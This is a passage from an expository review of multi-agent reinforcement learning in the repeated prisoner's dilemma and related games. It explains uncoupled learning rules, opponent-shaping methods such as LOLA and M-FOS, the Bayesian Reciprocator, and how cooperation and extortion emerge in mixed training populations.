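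### Learning from one's own payoffs alone

The Q-learners above see what their partner did. Economists call a learning rule "completely uncoupled" if the player sees only its own past actions and payoffs. The students in the minimal social situation were in this position, which is the first grade of representation.

In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) devised such a rule with wind farms in mind. Each turbine disturbs the air for the turbines behind it, so the setting that gives one turbine the most power can lower the whole farm's output. The turbines don't observe one another's settings, and engineers don't know exactly how the settings interact.

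Under the rule, each player keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rule also uses a small experimentation rate ε and a constant *c* that must be larger than the number of players.

- A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^*c* it tries another one. If its action and payoff both match the benchmark, it stays content.
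- If either of them differs, the player takes the new action and payoff *u* as its benchmark. It is then content with probability ε^(1−*u*) and otherwise discontent.
- A discontent player picks an action at random, takes the result as its benchmark, and becomes content with the same probability, ε^(1−*u*).

A high payoff thus makes a player more likely to become content, but any change in payoff, even a rise, usually makes a content player discontent. Adding 1 to the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma and dividing by 4 brings them into the required range. Suppose both players are discontent and ε is 0.01, so that all four combinations of moves are equally likely. The chance that both players become content after each combination is as follows.

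| Moves | Rescaled payoffs | Total | Chance that both become content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1% |
| One defects | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Both defect | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

For two players, the chance of settling into an outcome is ε raised to the power of 2 minus their total payoff. The chance of leaving doesn't depend on the total in this way, because a single experiment is usually enough to unsettle everyone, and a content player is equally likely to experiment in any settled outcome. The players therefore spend more time in outcomes with higher totals, which are easier to enter. Marden and colleagues proved that as ε approaches 0, the share of time spent in the outcomes with the highest total approaches 100%. In this game, mutual cooperation has the highest total.

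The theorem requires the game to be "interdependent", meaning that however the players are divided into two groups, each group can always change the payoff of someone in the other by changing its own actions. Otherwise discontent couldn't spread between the groups. The prisoner's dilemma is interdependent because each player's choice always affects the other's payoff. If two pairs play separate games, the condition doesn't hold, because neither pair can affect the other's payoffs.

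The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to emerge. If *c* is 3 and ε is 0.01, a content player experiments about once in a million rounds, so a pair that has settled into mutual defection stays there for about 500,000 rounds on average. When two discontent players both become content in the same round, they are both cooperating only about 58% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.0001 raises this to about 83%, but a content player then experiments only once in a trillion rounds.

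Later work addresses some of the rule's limits. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the result to games with random disturbances. Other researchers have sped up learning by letting players signal to each other whether they are content. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) cites two such methods with explicit guarantees for a finite number of rounds. But a player that receives these signals learns something about the others' state, so it no longer relies only on its own payoffs.

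It is also unclear whether these players are pursuing their own interests at all. A content cooperator that experiments with defection and earns 2 instead of 1 would keep defecting if it wanted the most reward for itself. Under the rule, with ε at 0.01, it instead becomes discontent 68% of the time and starts choosing at random, and this becomes more likely as ε shrinks.

Suppose a lone defector earned 4 instead of 2, while the lone cooperator still lost 1. The total would be 3, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. One player would then end up exploiting the other, and the exploited player would be content with the worst payoff in the game. That is reasonable for a wind farm, whose owner cares about total power, not which turbine produces it. Two people with separate interests would have less reason to adopt the rule.

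The rule also offers limited protection against a partner that doesn't follow it. With ε again at 0.01, a discontent player facing a constant defector becomes content after defecting about three times as often as after cooperating. So in roughly a quarter of cases it settles on cooperating with the defector and stays there for about a million rounds. A smaller ε makes this less likely but longer-lasting. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every player follows the rule.

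### Partners that learn in other ways

In both sets of proofs, all players use the same learning rule. In *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich (2011) instead ran tournaments between eleven different algorithms, none of which could see its partner's actions or payoffs. Each algorithm played every other algorithm and itself in twelve games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for 300,000 rounds at a time.

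The best performer on average was R-lopars, a new variant of Q-learning. It plays at random for the first 50 to 100 rounds and records its highest payoff. Then it sets all its Q-values as if it could earn that payoff forever, which is as optimistic as a Q-learner can reasonably be.

R-lopars stores only its own last action and payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is enough to infer what the partner did. For example, if a player cooperated and received the lowest payoff, its partner defected. R-lopars can therefore respond to its partner's behaviour without observing the partner or storing anything about it as a separate entity. Storing the payoff appears to matter, since a similar algorithm that stored only its own last action also did well on average, but did much worse than R-lopars when it played against itself.

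Two of the Q-learners differed only in their starting values, and the one with optimistic values earned more on average. Four algorithms kept no memory of earlier rounds and gradually adjusted their behaviour towards higher immediate reward. They mostly did poorly, except in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Two of the remaining algorithms were closely related to Pavlov. They repeat an action if its payoff meets an aspiration level, which starts high and adjusts with experience, whereas Pavlov uses a fixed threshold to separate wins from losses. They did very well against copies of themselves, but less well than R-lopars against other kinds of learner.

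In the prisoner's dilemma, one of these two came first with an average of 0.361 a round, and R-lopars came second with 0.360. Each player received 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, so even the highest average was closer to the payoff for mutual defection.

Crandall and colleagues also ran an evolutionary tournament, in which algorithms that earned more became more common in the next generation. R-lopars took over the entire population in the prisoner's dilemma. As an algorithm spreads, it meets its own copies more often, and R-lopars did well with its copies.

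## The case for modelling the partner as an agent

The second position is that an agent needs a distinct representation of its partner, at grade 4 or 5. Its strongest support comes from programs that account for how the partner learns and programs that infer what the partner wants.

### Why naive learners end in mutual defection

A policy-gradient learner stores its policy as a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma there can be as few as five: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner estimates how its total reward would change if it raised each parameter slightly, then adjusts them all in the direction that increases the reward.

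Write θ₁ for the agent's parameters and θ₂ for the partner's, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for the total reward each can expect. The basic update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, a list of the slopes of V₁ with respect to the agent's own parameters, and δ is the step size. An agent that follows this rule is a naive learner because the formula treats the partner's parameters, θ₂, as fixed.

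A naive learner does respond to how its partner reacts within the game. On the usual payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose the partner's probability of cooperating is higher by *g* after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating once then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its discounted payoff from the next round by 2γ*g* on average. The agent gains overall if *g* exceeds 1/(2γ), which is about 0.52 when γ is 0.96. Against tit-for-tat, *g* is 1, so a naive learner will learn to cooperate.

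Two new learners with random policies usually have margins well below 0.52. Each gains by defecting more, and neither has a reason to increase its own margin. A larger margin would eventually benefit the learner because its partner would learn to cooperate in response, but the update leaves out the change in θ₂ that produces this benefit.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners on this game 50 times, with γ at 0.96. Their version subtracts 2 from every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. With the 2 added back, the learners averaged 0.02 a round at the end of training, almost exactly the payoff for permanent mutual defection. Sampling error can't explain this, since the learners calculated their slopes exactly. But the result doesn't cover every reward-driven rule, because some of the Q-learners described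 earlier did escape mutual defection.

### Learning through the partner's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an update that includes the missing benefit. Its derivation has three steps.

1. Predict how the partner will change its parameters if it takes one naive step of size η:

   Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

2. Aim for a high reward after that step instead of before it. If the step is small, the reward is approximately

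   V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

3. Differentiate this with respect to θ₁. The partner's step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent plays. Treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant gives

   θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first two terms are the naive update. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain or lose if the partner changed its policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns. Their product pushes the agent towards behaviour that teaches the partner to benefit the agent.

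The effect appears in a simplified case where the agent cooperates with probability *a* after the partner cooperates and *b* after the partner defects. The partner cooperates with probability *q* whatever the agent does. If we ignore discounting, the agent cooperates in a share *p* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* of rounds, so its average payoff is 2*q* − *p* and the partner's is 2*p* − *q*.

If all three probabilities start at 0.5, the naive slopes for *a* and *b* are both −0.5, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff and cannot affect the partner while *q* is held fixed. The extra term adds the partner's response, with η set to 0.25. The agent would gain 2 for each unit increase in *q*. Raising *a* by one unit raises the partner's slope by 2, and raising *b* by one unit lowers it by 2. The extra term is therefore 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*. The full slopes are then 0.5 and −1.5,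 so the agent starts to reward cooperation and punish defection.

With δ at 0.1, and a partner that takes naive steps of size 0.25, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Updates | *a* | *b* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

At first, the partner learns to defect. Once the difference between *a* and *b* passes one half, cooperation becomes profitable for the partner and *q* begins to rise. Without the extra term, *q* would reach 0 after two updates and stay there.

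Predicting the partner's next learning step is not enough to get this result. An agent that only predicted the fall in *q* from 0.5 to 0.25 would still find that cooperating lowered its payoff by 1 and gained it nothing in return. Earlier methods used such predictions to choose a best response. Foerster and colleagues consider it crucial that LOLA also differentiates through the partner's learning step, so that the agent accounts for its own influence on what the partner learns.

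In the full game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 a round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, the figures were 0.83 and 66%. Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA with naive learning, with these average payoffs (the agent's own first):

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive agent** | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.72 |
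| **LOLA agent** | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 |

The agent earns more with LOLA whichever of the two learning rules its partner uses, so the choice between the rules is not a dilemma, even though the game itself is one. LOLA agents cooperate because it raises their own reward, not out of concern for their partner's welfare.

### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues then tried LOLA with neural networks in the Coin Game. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear one at a time. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two players who take every coin they can reach therefore average 0 points.

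Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters. That drop cut the pair's average gain by two-thirds, from about 0.6 points per coin to about 0.2, because each coin earns the pair 1 point, with 2 deducted if the wrong player takes it.

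To estimate its partner's parameters, each agent fitted a network to the partner's recent moves. The agent couldn't recover the real parameters, because many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour, and the errors carried over into its prediction of the partner's learning step. LOLA's best results thus depended on information that an agent would rarely have about a stranger.

These results date from 2017, and later research found further problems with LOLA. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA typically learns reciprocity when policies are simple, but not when neural networks represent them. One reason is that LOLA can produce different updates for two networks that behave identically but encode their behaviour differently. The paper introduces POLA, whose ideal form gives both networks the same update. That form usually requires too much computation,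 but approximations of it learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA, including when agents had to model their partners from observation. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) says that POLA achieves cooperation that partners cannot exploit in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game.

### Staying cooperative

Naive learners might still do well if they started with a cooperative policy. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) tested this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where agents played one round between updates and each could simulate the other's decision before making its own. To prevent endless simulation, each agent had to skip the simulation at least 0.1% of the time.

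The agents began close to a policy of conditional cooperation. They simulated their partner about 95% of the time, and cooperated about 95% of the time if the simulated partner cooperated and about 5% if it defected. Over 100 runs, pairs of naive learners and LOLA agents both started with high levels of cooperation. The naive pairs began to cooperate less after a few hundred updates, while the LOLA pairs maintained high cooperation for all 1,000.

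The naive agents first departed from this policy by becoming more generous. If the partner nearly always reciprocates, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, since this avoids retaliation for an occasional defection. The naive agents therefore simulated less. But an agent that cooperates unconditionally gives its partner no reason to cooperate, and the partner also became less willing to reward cooperation. A LOLA agent's extra term counteracts this drift, because unconditional cooperation would teach the partner to defect.

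This is direct evidence on stability. The naive learners started out cooperating but stopped, although they could predict their partner's decision almost perfectly. They had no model of how the partner would learn. However, the experiment covers only 1,000 updates, and the partners could see each other's policies and used the same algorithm. Hutter also found that cooperation depended on the assumed size of the partner's step, η. LOLA pairs that started from random policies were almost certain to cooperate when η was about three times δ, and less likely to when η was much smaller or larger.

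### Partners that are not naive

LOLA's formula for Δθ₂ assumes a naive partner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each predicts the other wrongly. An agent could instead predict a LOLA step, but then a partner of the same kind would need to predict that more complicated step, and so on without end. *LOQA* (2024) describes a method called COLA as an attempt to resolve this inconsistency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that COLA learns the update steps directly instead of working through the levels of prediction one by one.

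The false assumption can lower the players' total payoff. In the "tandem game", which Hutter analyses, the players choose numbers *x* and *y*. The first player receives 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)² and the second 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)². Each wants to choose a high number, but both lose if the sum is too large. Two naive learners settle on numbers that sum to 1, for a total payoff of 0. A LOLA agent raises its number because it expects its partner to respond with a lower one. When both players do this with η at 0.1, the sum settles at about 1.31 and the total payoff is −0.82.

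The same thing happens in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which each driver scores −100 in a crash and no lower than −1 otherwise. Pairs of naive learners averaged about 0, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96. A LOLA agent learns to drive straight on, which works against most learners because they learn to swerve, but leads to a crash when the other driver is also a LOLA agent.

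Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) let LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma predict more of their partner's naive learning steps. Pairs cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many ahead, because each agent tried to extort the other.

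Extortion means making cooperation the partner's best reply while taking the larger share of the gains. For example, an agent might cooperate 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then averages 0.2 a round, while the extorting agent averages 1.4. The partner would get 0 by always defecting, so a naive learner facing this policy will learn to cooperate despite getting the smaller share.

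### Shaping without a built-in learning rule

Lu and colleagues' method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), does not give the agent a model of how its partner learns. It treats a series of games as one larger game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next game and the reward is what that policy earns. The partner updates its own policy after every game, by whatever rule it uses. An ordinary reward-driven algorithm then learns which sequence of policies brings the most reward over 100 games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) treats this as one of two main approaches to shaping. The other is LOLA's, which uses a built-in model of the partner's update.

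The shaping agent can learn about its partner's learning because the two update at different speeds. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes training in which the partner updates after each game, while the shaping agent remembers the games played so far and changes its own parameters only at the end of a series of games. Within a series, the partner therefore learns in a regular way, and the shaping agent can discover the consequences by trial and error.

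Lu and colleagues reported these results for the prisoner's dilemma, again with 2 added to the payoffs:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| M-FOS, naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner does worse against M-FOS than it would by always defecting, which guarantees a score of at least 0. The naive learner updates its policy in small steps, and M-FOS repeatedly changes its own policy before the learner can adapt. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate the best reply. M-FOS still averaged 1.29 against this partner, using a policy close to a standard extortion strategy.

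M-FOS's score against LOLA depends on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result. One optimiser produced the exploitation in the table. With the other, M-FOS and LOLA ended up cooperating, at about 0.97 and 0.98 a round.

Two M-FOS agents also needed a special training schedule to cooperate. At first they met only naive learners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents. By the end, the agents had largely learned tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained only with one another failed to escape mutual defection, while those trained with a mixture of naive and learning-aware partners moved from extortion to cooperation. They also found that the M-FOS rule led to defection when they applied it to neural networks with a long memory, even in a mixed group.

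Even when M-FOS extorts a naive learner, the two earn more together (1.35) than a pair of naive learners (0.04), but the naive learner earns less than it would with another naive learner. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, M-FOS stopped extorting when its reward was the average payoff of all players instead of its own, and then led its partners to full cooperation. An agent that is aware of its partner's learning can influence the partner, but whether it uses that influence to extort or to cooperate depends on its reward.

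Whether M-FOS models its partner as an agent is also debatable. It has no formula for the partner's learning and no component that predicts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Lu and colleagues gave it the partner's current policy as an input, so they had already separated the partner from the rest of the world. In the Coin Game it received only records of past play, yet it still learned to influence a naive partner, and pairs of M-FOS agents did well together. This supports the claim that an agent must be sensitive to its partner's learning, but weakens the claim that it needs an explicit model of that learning.

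### Inferring what the partner wants

LOLA and M-FOS account for what a partner will learn to do, but not for why it defected. Kleiman-Weiner's Bayesian Reciprocator tries to infer the partner's motives. It assigns a probability to each kind of partner it might be facing, updates these probabilities as it observes the partner's actions, and cooperates with partners it believes are of its own kind.

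The program chooses the action with the highest value of

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ(Uⱼ = Uᵢ)

Rᵢ is the Reciprocator's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and Bᵢⱼ(Uⱼ = Uᵢ) is the Reciprocator's belief that *j* has the same utility function. A Reciprocator values its partner's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that the partner is also a Reciprocator, and ignores that payoff if it is certain that the partner is not.

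Suppose the program can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3. With a belief of *B*, giving is worth −1 + 3*B* and keeping is worth 0, so it gives if *B* is greater than one third. Kleiman-Weiner set the initial belief at 0.5, which makes giving worth 0.5, so a Reciprocator will help a stranger in this game. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where a cooperator gives up 1 and its partner gains 2, a Reciprocator would be indifferent about helping a stranger, because *B* would have to be greater than one half.

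Two other types of player serve as the main alternatives. A Selfish player values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player always values everyone's payoff as much as its own. After each action, the Reciprocator updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type ∝ (probability that this type would act this way) × (old belief in the type)

Players sometimes make mistakes. If the error rate is ε, the program assigns probability 1 − ε to the action a type would prefer, and ε divided by the number of available actions to each alternative.

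Take an error rate of 2.5% and initial beliefs of 50% for Reciprocator and 25% each for Selfish and Altruistic. If the players take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give 3, the updates lead to these beliefs:

| What happens | Belief that the partner is a Reciprocator | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Partner gives | 66% | Give |
| Partner keeps, unprovoked | 2.5% | Keep |
| Agent keeps by mistake, then partner keeps | 66% | Give |
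| Agent keeps by mistake, then partner gives | 2.5% | Keep |
| Partner gives once, then keeps | 50% | Give |
| Partner gives twice, then keeps | 66% | Give |

In the last two rows, the agent itself has given throughout.

The program interprets a partner's refusal to give according to what came before. If the refusal was unprovoked, the partner is probably selfish. If the agent had just refused to give, a Reciprocator would also have refused, so the refusal is instead evidence that the partner is not an altruist. After two gifts, the program treats a refusal as a likely mistake. Tit-for-tat defects after all of these refusals.

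The fourth row shows a drawback of the program, which is that it exploits partners that cooperate unconditionally. The Reciprocator aims to benefit only its own type, so it stops giving to a partner that gives after a refusal, since that partner is probably altruistic.

The third row requires the program to track what its partner believes. A Reciprocator partner keeps only because it now thinks that the agent is selfish. In principle this leads to another regress, with each player modelling the other's model of itself. Kleiman-Weiner avoids it by assuming that players who watched the same events know that they did. The program then needs only one set of beliefs for each group of observers, those an outsider would form from what the whole group saw.

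### Games that never repeat

To play tit-for-tat, a player must know which action counts as cooperation. Kleiman-Weiner built the Game Generator as an environment that doesn't provide this information. Each round, it gives one player a new decision with a random number of options, random costs and random benefits to others. One option is always to do nothing. The actions have no labels, and no two games are exactly alike.

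Ten players at a time took part in a simulation of evolution. At each step, one player usually copied another's type, with successful types more likely to be copied, but occasionally switched type at random. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. With fewer interactions, Selfish players won because Reciprocators had too little time to identify them and withhold help. When pairs interacted nine times, Reciprocators stayed ahead as long as the error rate was below 30%.

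The same program could also cooperate with players it had never met, by watching how they treated others. In these tests, no pair interacted more than once. If enough interactions were public, Reciprocators became the most common type, and they could sustain cooperation even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes. They were more sensitive to errors of observation, and Selfish players took over when players misperceived at least 7.5% of the actions they saw. This is because players who think they saw the same events can then have different beliefs about what happened.

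Tit-for-tat and win–stay, lose–shift cannot play in the Game Generator, so these results do not compare them with the Reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner compared all three in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with populations of 100. The other competitors included constant defection, constant cooperation, an extortion strategy and two variants of tit-for-tat that are more forgiving.

Without the Reciprocator, constant defection was the most common strategy except when errors were rare and games were long, or when cooperation was especially valuable. In those exceptions, win–stay, lose–shift did best if both players moved at once, and Forgiver did best if they took turns. Forgiver defects only after it cooperated and its partner defected. Once the Reciprocator joined, it became the most common strategy in nearly every condition, using the same settings for both versions of the game. The fixed rules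 stopped sustaining cooperation when the error rate exceeded about 10%, but the Reciprocator still beat its rivals at two to three times that rate.

Part of this advantage comes from memory. Tit-for-tat and win–stay, lose–shift respond only to the last round, whereas the Reciprocator can weigh one defection against a long record of cooperation. It is also much harder to exploit than win–stay, lose–shift. A rule that counted past defections would have some of the same benefits without inferring motives.

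### What the Reciprocator is given

The Reciprocator does not have to find out which parts of its world are agents, because it receives a list of players and a record of who did what. It also starts with a list of the types it may meet, and in the evolutionary contests Kleiman-Weiner included every competing type on that list. When it plays against tit-for-tat, for example, it already has a working copy of tit-for-tat among its hypotheses. Its calculations also use the correct error rate.

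A partner whose type is not on the program's list would be a harder test. The program would have to treat the partner as whichever known type best fitted the partner's behaviour, and might mistake a cooperative stranger for a selfish one. Kleiman-Weiner found that the results held when the initial belief in meeting another Reciprocator varied, but this changes only the probabilities assigned to the listed types. The paper leaves learning new types from experience for future work.

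Unlike its selfish rivals, the Reciprocator also values other players' payoffs, so its success may not come from inference alone. Altruistic players value them too, but they give to everyone, and Selfish players exploit them. Inferring a partner's type lets the Reciprocator be more selective. But even a Selfish player that knew its partner's type perfectly would refuse to give up 1 so that its partner gains 3, because it considers only its own payoff from the current choice, and giving always lowers that payoff.

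## The case for one predictive model with no built-in division

LOLA and the Bayesian Reciprocator both rely on a designer to identify the partner in advance. An agent could instead learn a single model that predicts everything it observes. If its partner retaliates, repays favours or learns, those patterns will appear in the agent's observations, and a good enough model could pick them up. On this view, an agent has to anticipate how others will respond, but the designer doesn't have to identify them.

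The main experiment supporting this position comes from Weis and colleagues. They argue that learning-aware methods such as LOLA are unnecessarily complicated, and that ordinary training produces cooperation if the agents meet sufficiently varied partners.

### Training in a mixed group

The agents play the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as before. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy that responds only to the previous round. The fixed strategy's probabilities of cooperating are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has. It sees only the record of the game so far, which it processes with a small recurrent network, a network that carries a memory from one round to the next.

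Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One of them, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is purely reward-driven. The network chooses a move and also estimates V, the total reward still to come. In the method's simplest form, the agent then compares each round with what it expected:

A = *r* + γV(after the round) − V(before the round)

If A is positive, the move becomes more likely in that situation, and if A is negative, it becomes less likely. Suppose the agent expected 5 more points, earned 1 and now expects 4.5 more. Ignoring discounting, A is 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, so the agent will make that move more often. A2C learns and acts without predicting what its partner will do.

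The other method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is the one described earlier as an example of the third grade of representation. Its network predicts the agent's own moves along with everything else. The agent chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

*p*(*a*) · exp(β Q(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the network's predicted probability that the agent chooses *a*, and Q(*a*) is the average return when the network simulates the next fifteen rounds after *a*. The constant β is only 0.01, so each improvement is slight. If the network assigns both actions equal probability but predicts 15 more points for cooperating, the probability of cooperating rises from 50% to about 54%.

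These slight improvements add up because training runs in 30 phases. In each phase the agents play 20,000 games, and a fresh network then learns from all the games so far. Its predictions of the agent's behaviour therefore include some of the earlier improvements. Before the first phase, a network learns from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

Weis and colleagues report that the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods, in ten training runs with different random starts. The success of A2C complicates the case for predictive models, because A2C treats its partner as part of the environment and predicts only its own future reward. The result also supports the claim that reward-driven rules are enough, at least for agents that can remember a whole game, unlike the table-based learners in earlier sections, which remembered at most one round.

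### From adaptation to extortion

It is easier to see what the fixed strategies contribute with a simpler kind that depends only on the agent's last move. It cooperates with probability *a* after the agent cooperates and *b* after the agent defects. If we ignore discounting, the agent does better by cooperating with it only if *a* − *b* is greater than one half, as in the LOLA example. When *a* and *b* are random numbers between 0 and 1, this is true of only one strategy in eight.

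An agent that had to treat all these partners alike would do best to defect against every one of them. An agent can do better by watching how each partner responds for a few rounds, then cooperating with the one in eight that makes cooperation worthwhile. This is in-context learning, because the agent adapts during the game while its network's weights stay the same. Weis and colleagues confirmed that this ability develops. They trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies, and when they tested it on particular strategies, it found the best reply to each within a single game.

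An agent that adapts to its partner can also be exploited, because the partner can influence what it adapts to. Weis and colleagues froze the weights of this agent and trained a new PPI agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The new agent received more than the frozen one, but its reward of about 0.9 a round was slightly less than the 1 each would have received from full mutual cooperation.

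In the same test with A2C agents, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round. The frozen A2C agent may have been easier to exploit, or the new one may have found a better way to exploit it. The new agent played irregularly, which suggests a complicated strategy tailored to that one partner.

### From extortion to cooperation

In the next test, two PPI agents trained against each other after both had learned to extort, and both became cooperative. Within a game, each agent pressured the other into cooperating more. The weight updates reinforced this shift toward cooperation from one game to the next.

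Two extorters end up cooperating because each learns with a partner that responds to cooperation. Suppose that each cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. If these policies never changed, cooperation would soon die out. But an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and gains, on average, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points in the next round, so both agents learn to cooperate more. If one raises its rate to 80%, the other gains 1.6 points by cooperating, which strengthens its incentive. Two constant defectors don't have this incentive, because neither responds to cooperation.

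When agents train in a mixed group, the fixed strategies force them to keep adapting, adapting makes them open to extortion, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. Weis and colleagues found signs of this early in training, when agents of both kinds tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more as it went on. The agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

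Meulemans and colleagues first described this route from extortion to cooperation in 2024, for agents that learn at two different speeds, as in M-FOS. In their version, a learning-aware agent extorts a naive learner. Even a learning-aware agent that started by always defecting learned to do this, and so escaped mutual defection.

This also explains why groups of only learning-aware agents fail. No agent in such a group ever observes a partner learning, so none can discover that constant defection teaches partners to defect, or that reciprocity teaches them to cooperate. Agents get this experience from naive learners.

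### Learning-aware policy gradients

To train neural networks in this way, Meulemans and colleagues devised co-agent learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG), a rule that credits a move with its effect on a partner's learning across parallel games. Suppose a naive partner plays 100 games in parallel and then updates its policy on the average result. A single move by the agent has only a small influence on that update, but the update changes the partner's behaviour in all 100 of the next games. An ordinary policy-gradient method credits the move only with later rewards in its own sequence of games, so it misses the effect on the other 99.

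COALA-PG credits each move with the later rewards averaged over all 100 sequences. It then adds up the contributions from the different games, because averaging them would make the agent's influence on its partner seem to vanish as the number of games grew. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns.

In a mixed group playing the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this rule extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's behaviour.

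Meulemans and colleagues also tested the rule in a game where two players pick apples beside a river. The apples grow faster when the river is clean, but cleaning takes time that a player could spend picking. Each player can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. Agents trained with two other methods left all the cleaning to their naive partners. COALA-PG agents did some of it themselves, though less than their partners, and their partners learned to zap less often. The COALA-PG agents earned about 60% more than the agents trained with the other methods, and their partners earned about 40% more than the partners of those other agents. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group also learned to cooperate with each other in this game.

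This approach still requires a designer to decide which agents are naive and which are learning-aware. In the later experiment, every learning agent is both. Each adapts quickly within a game, as a naive learner would, and its weights change slowly from game to game, so it can learn to influence partners that adapt.

### Two changes that led to defection

In one of two tests of their explanation, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, so the learning agents met only each other. Both PPI and A2C agents ended up defecting. For PPI, they also replaced the games it learned from before training with random sequences of moves, so either change could have caused the defection. A2C does no such preliminary learning, so removing the fixed strategies is enough to explain its defection.

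In the other test, they kept the mixed group but identified the partner at the start of each game. The network received all of a fixed-strategy partner's probabilities of cooperating and defecting, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learning agent. Agents of both kinds again ended up defecting.

The agents had more information about their partners but cooperated less, which looks like evidence against modelling the partner. Weis and colleagues explain that the agents no longer needed to infer anything during the game, so they did not need to develop in-context learning. The labels may also have split the training into two separate tasks. A row of zeros identifies the partner as a learner, so an agent can treat learners differently from other partners. Its games with learners would then resemble those in the group without fixed strategies, which also ended in defection.

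The agents that did cooperate also modelled their partners. To adapt to an unlabelled partner, a network has to learn from the record of the game how that partner responds. The PPI network meets Albrecht and Stone's definition of a model of another agent because it predicts its partner's next move, although its designers never separated the partner from everything else it predicts. The test therefore compares two ways an agent can get information about its partner, by inferring it or by being given a label, and the result favours inference.

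The labels were also oddly chosen, since they fully described the partners that could not learn but included nothing about the behaviour of those that could. LOLA uses its partner's current policy to predict what the partner will learn next. A fairer test of explicit modelling would give the agents this kind of information about the other learners.

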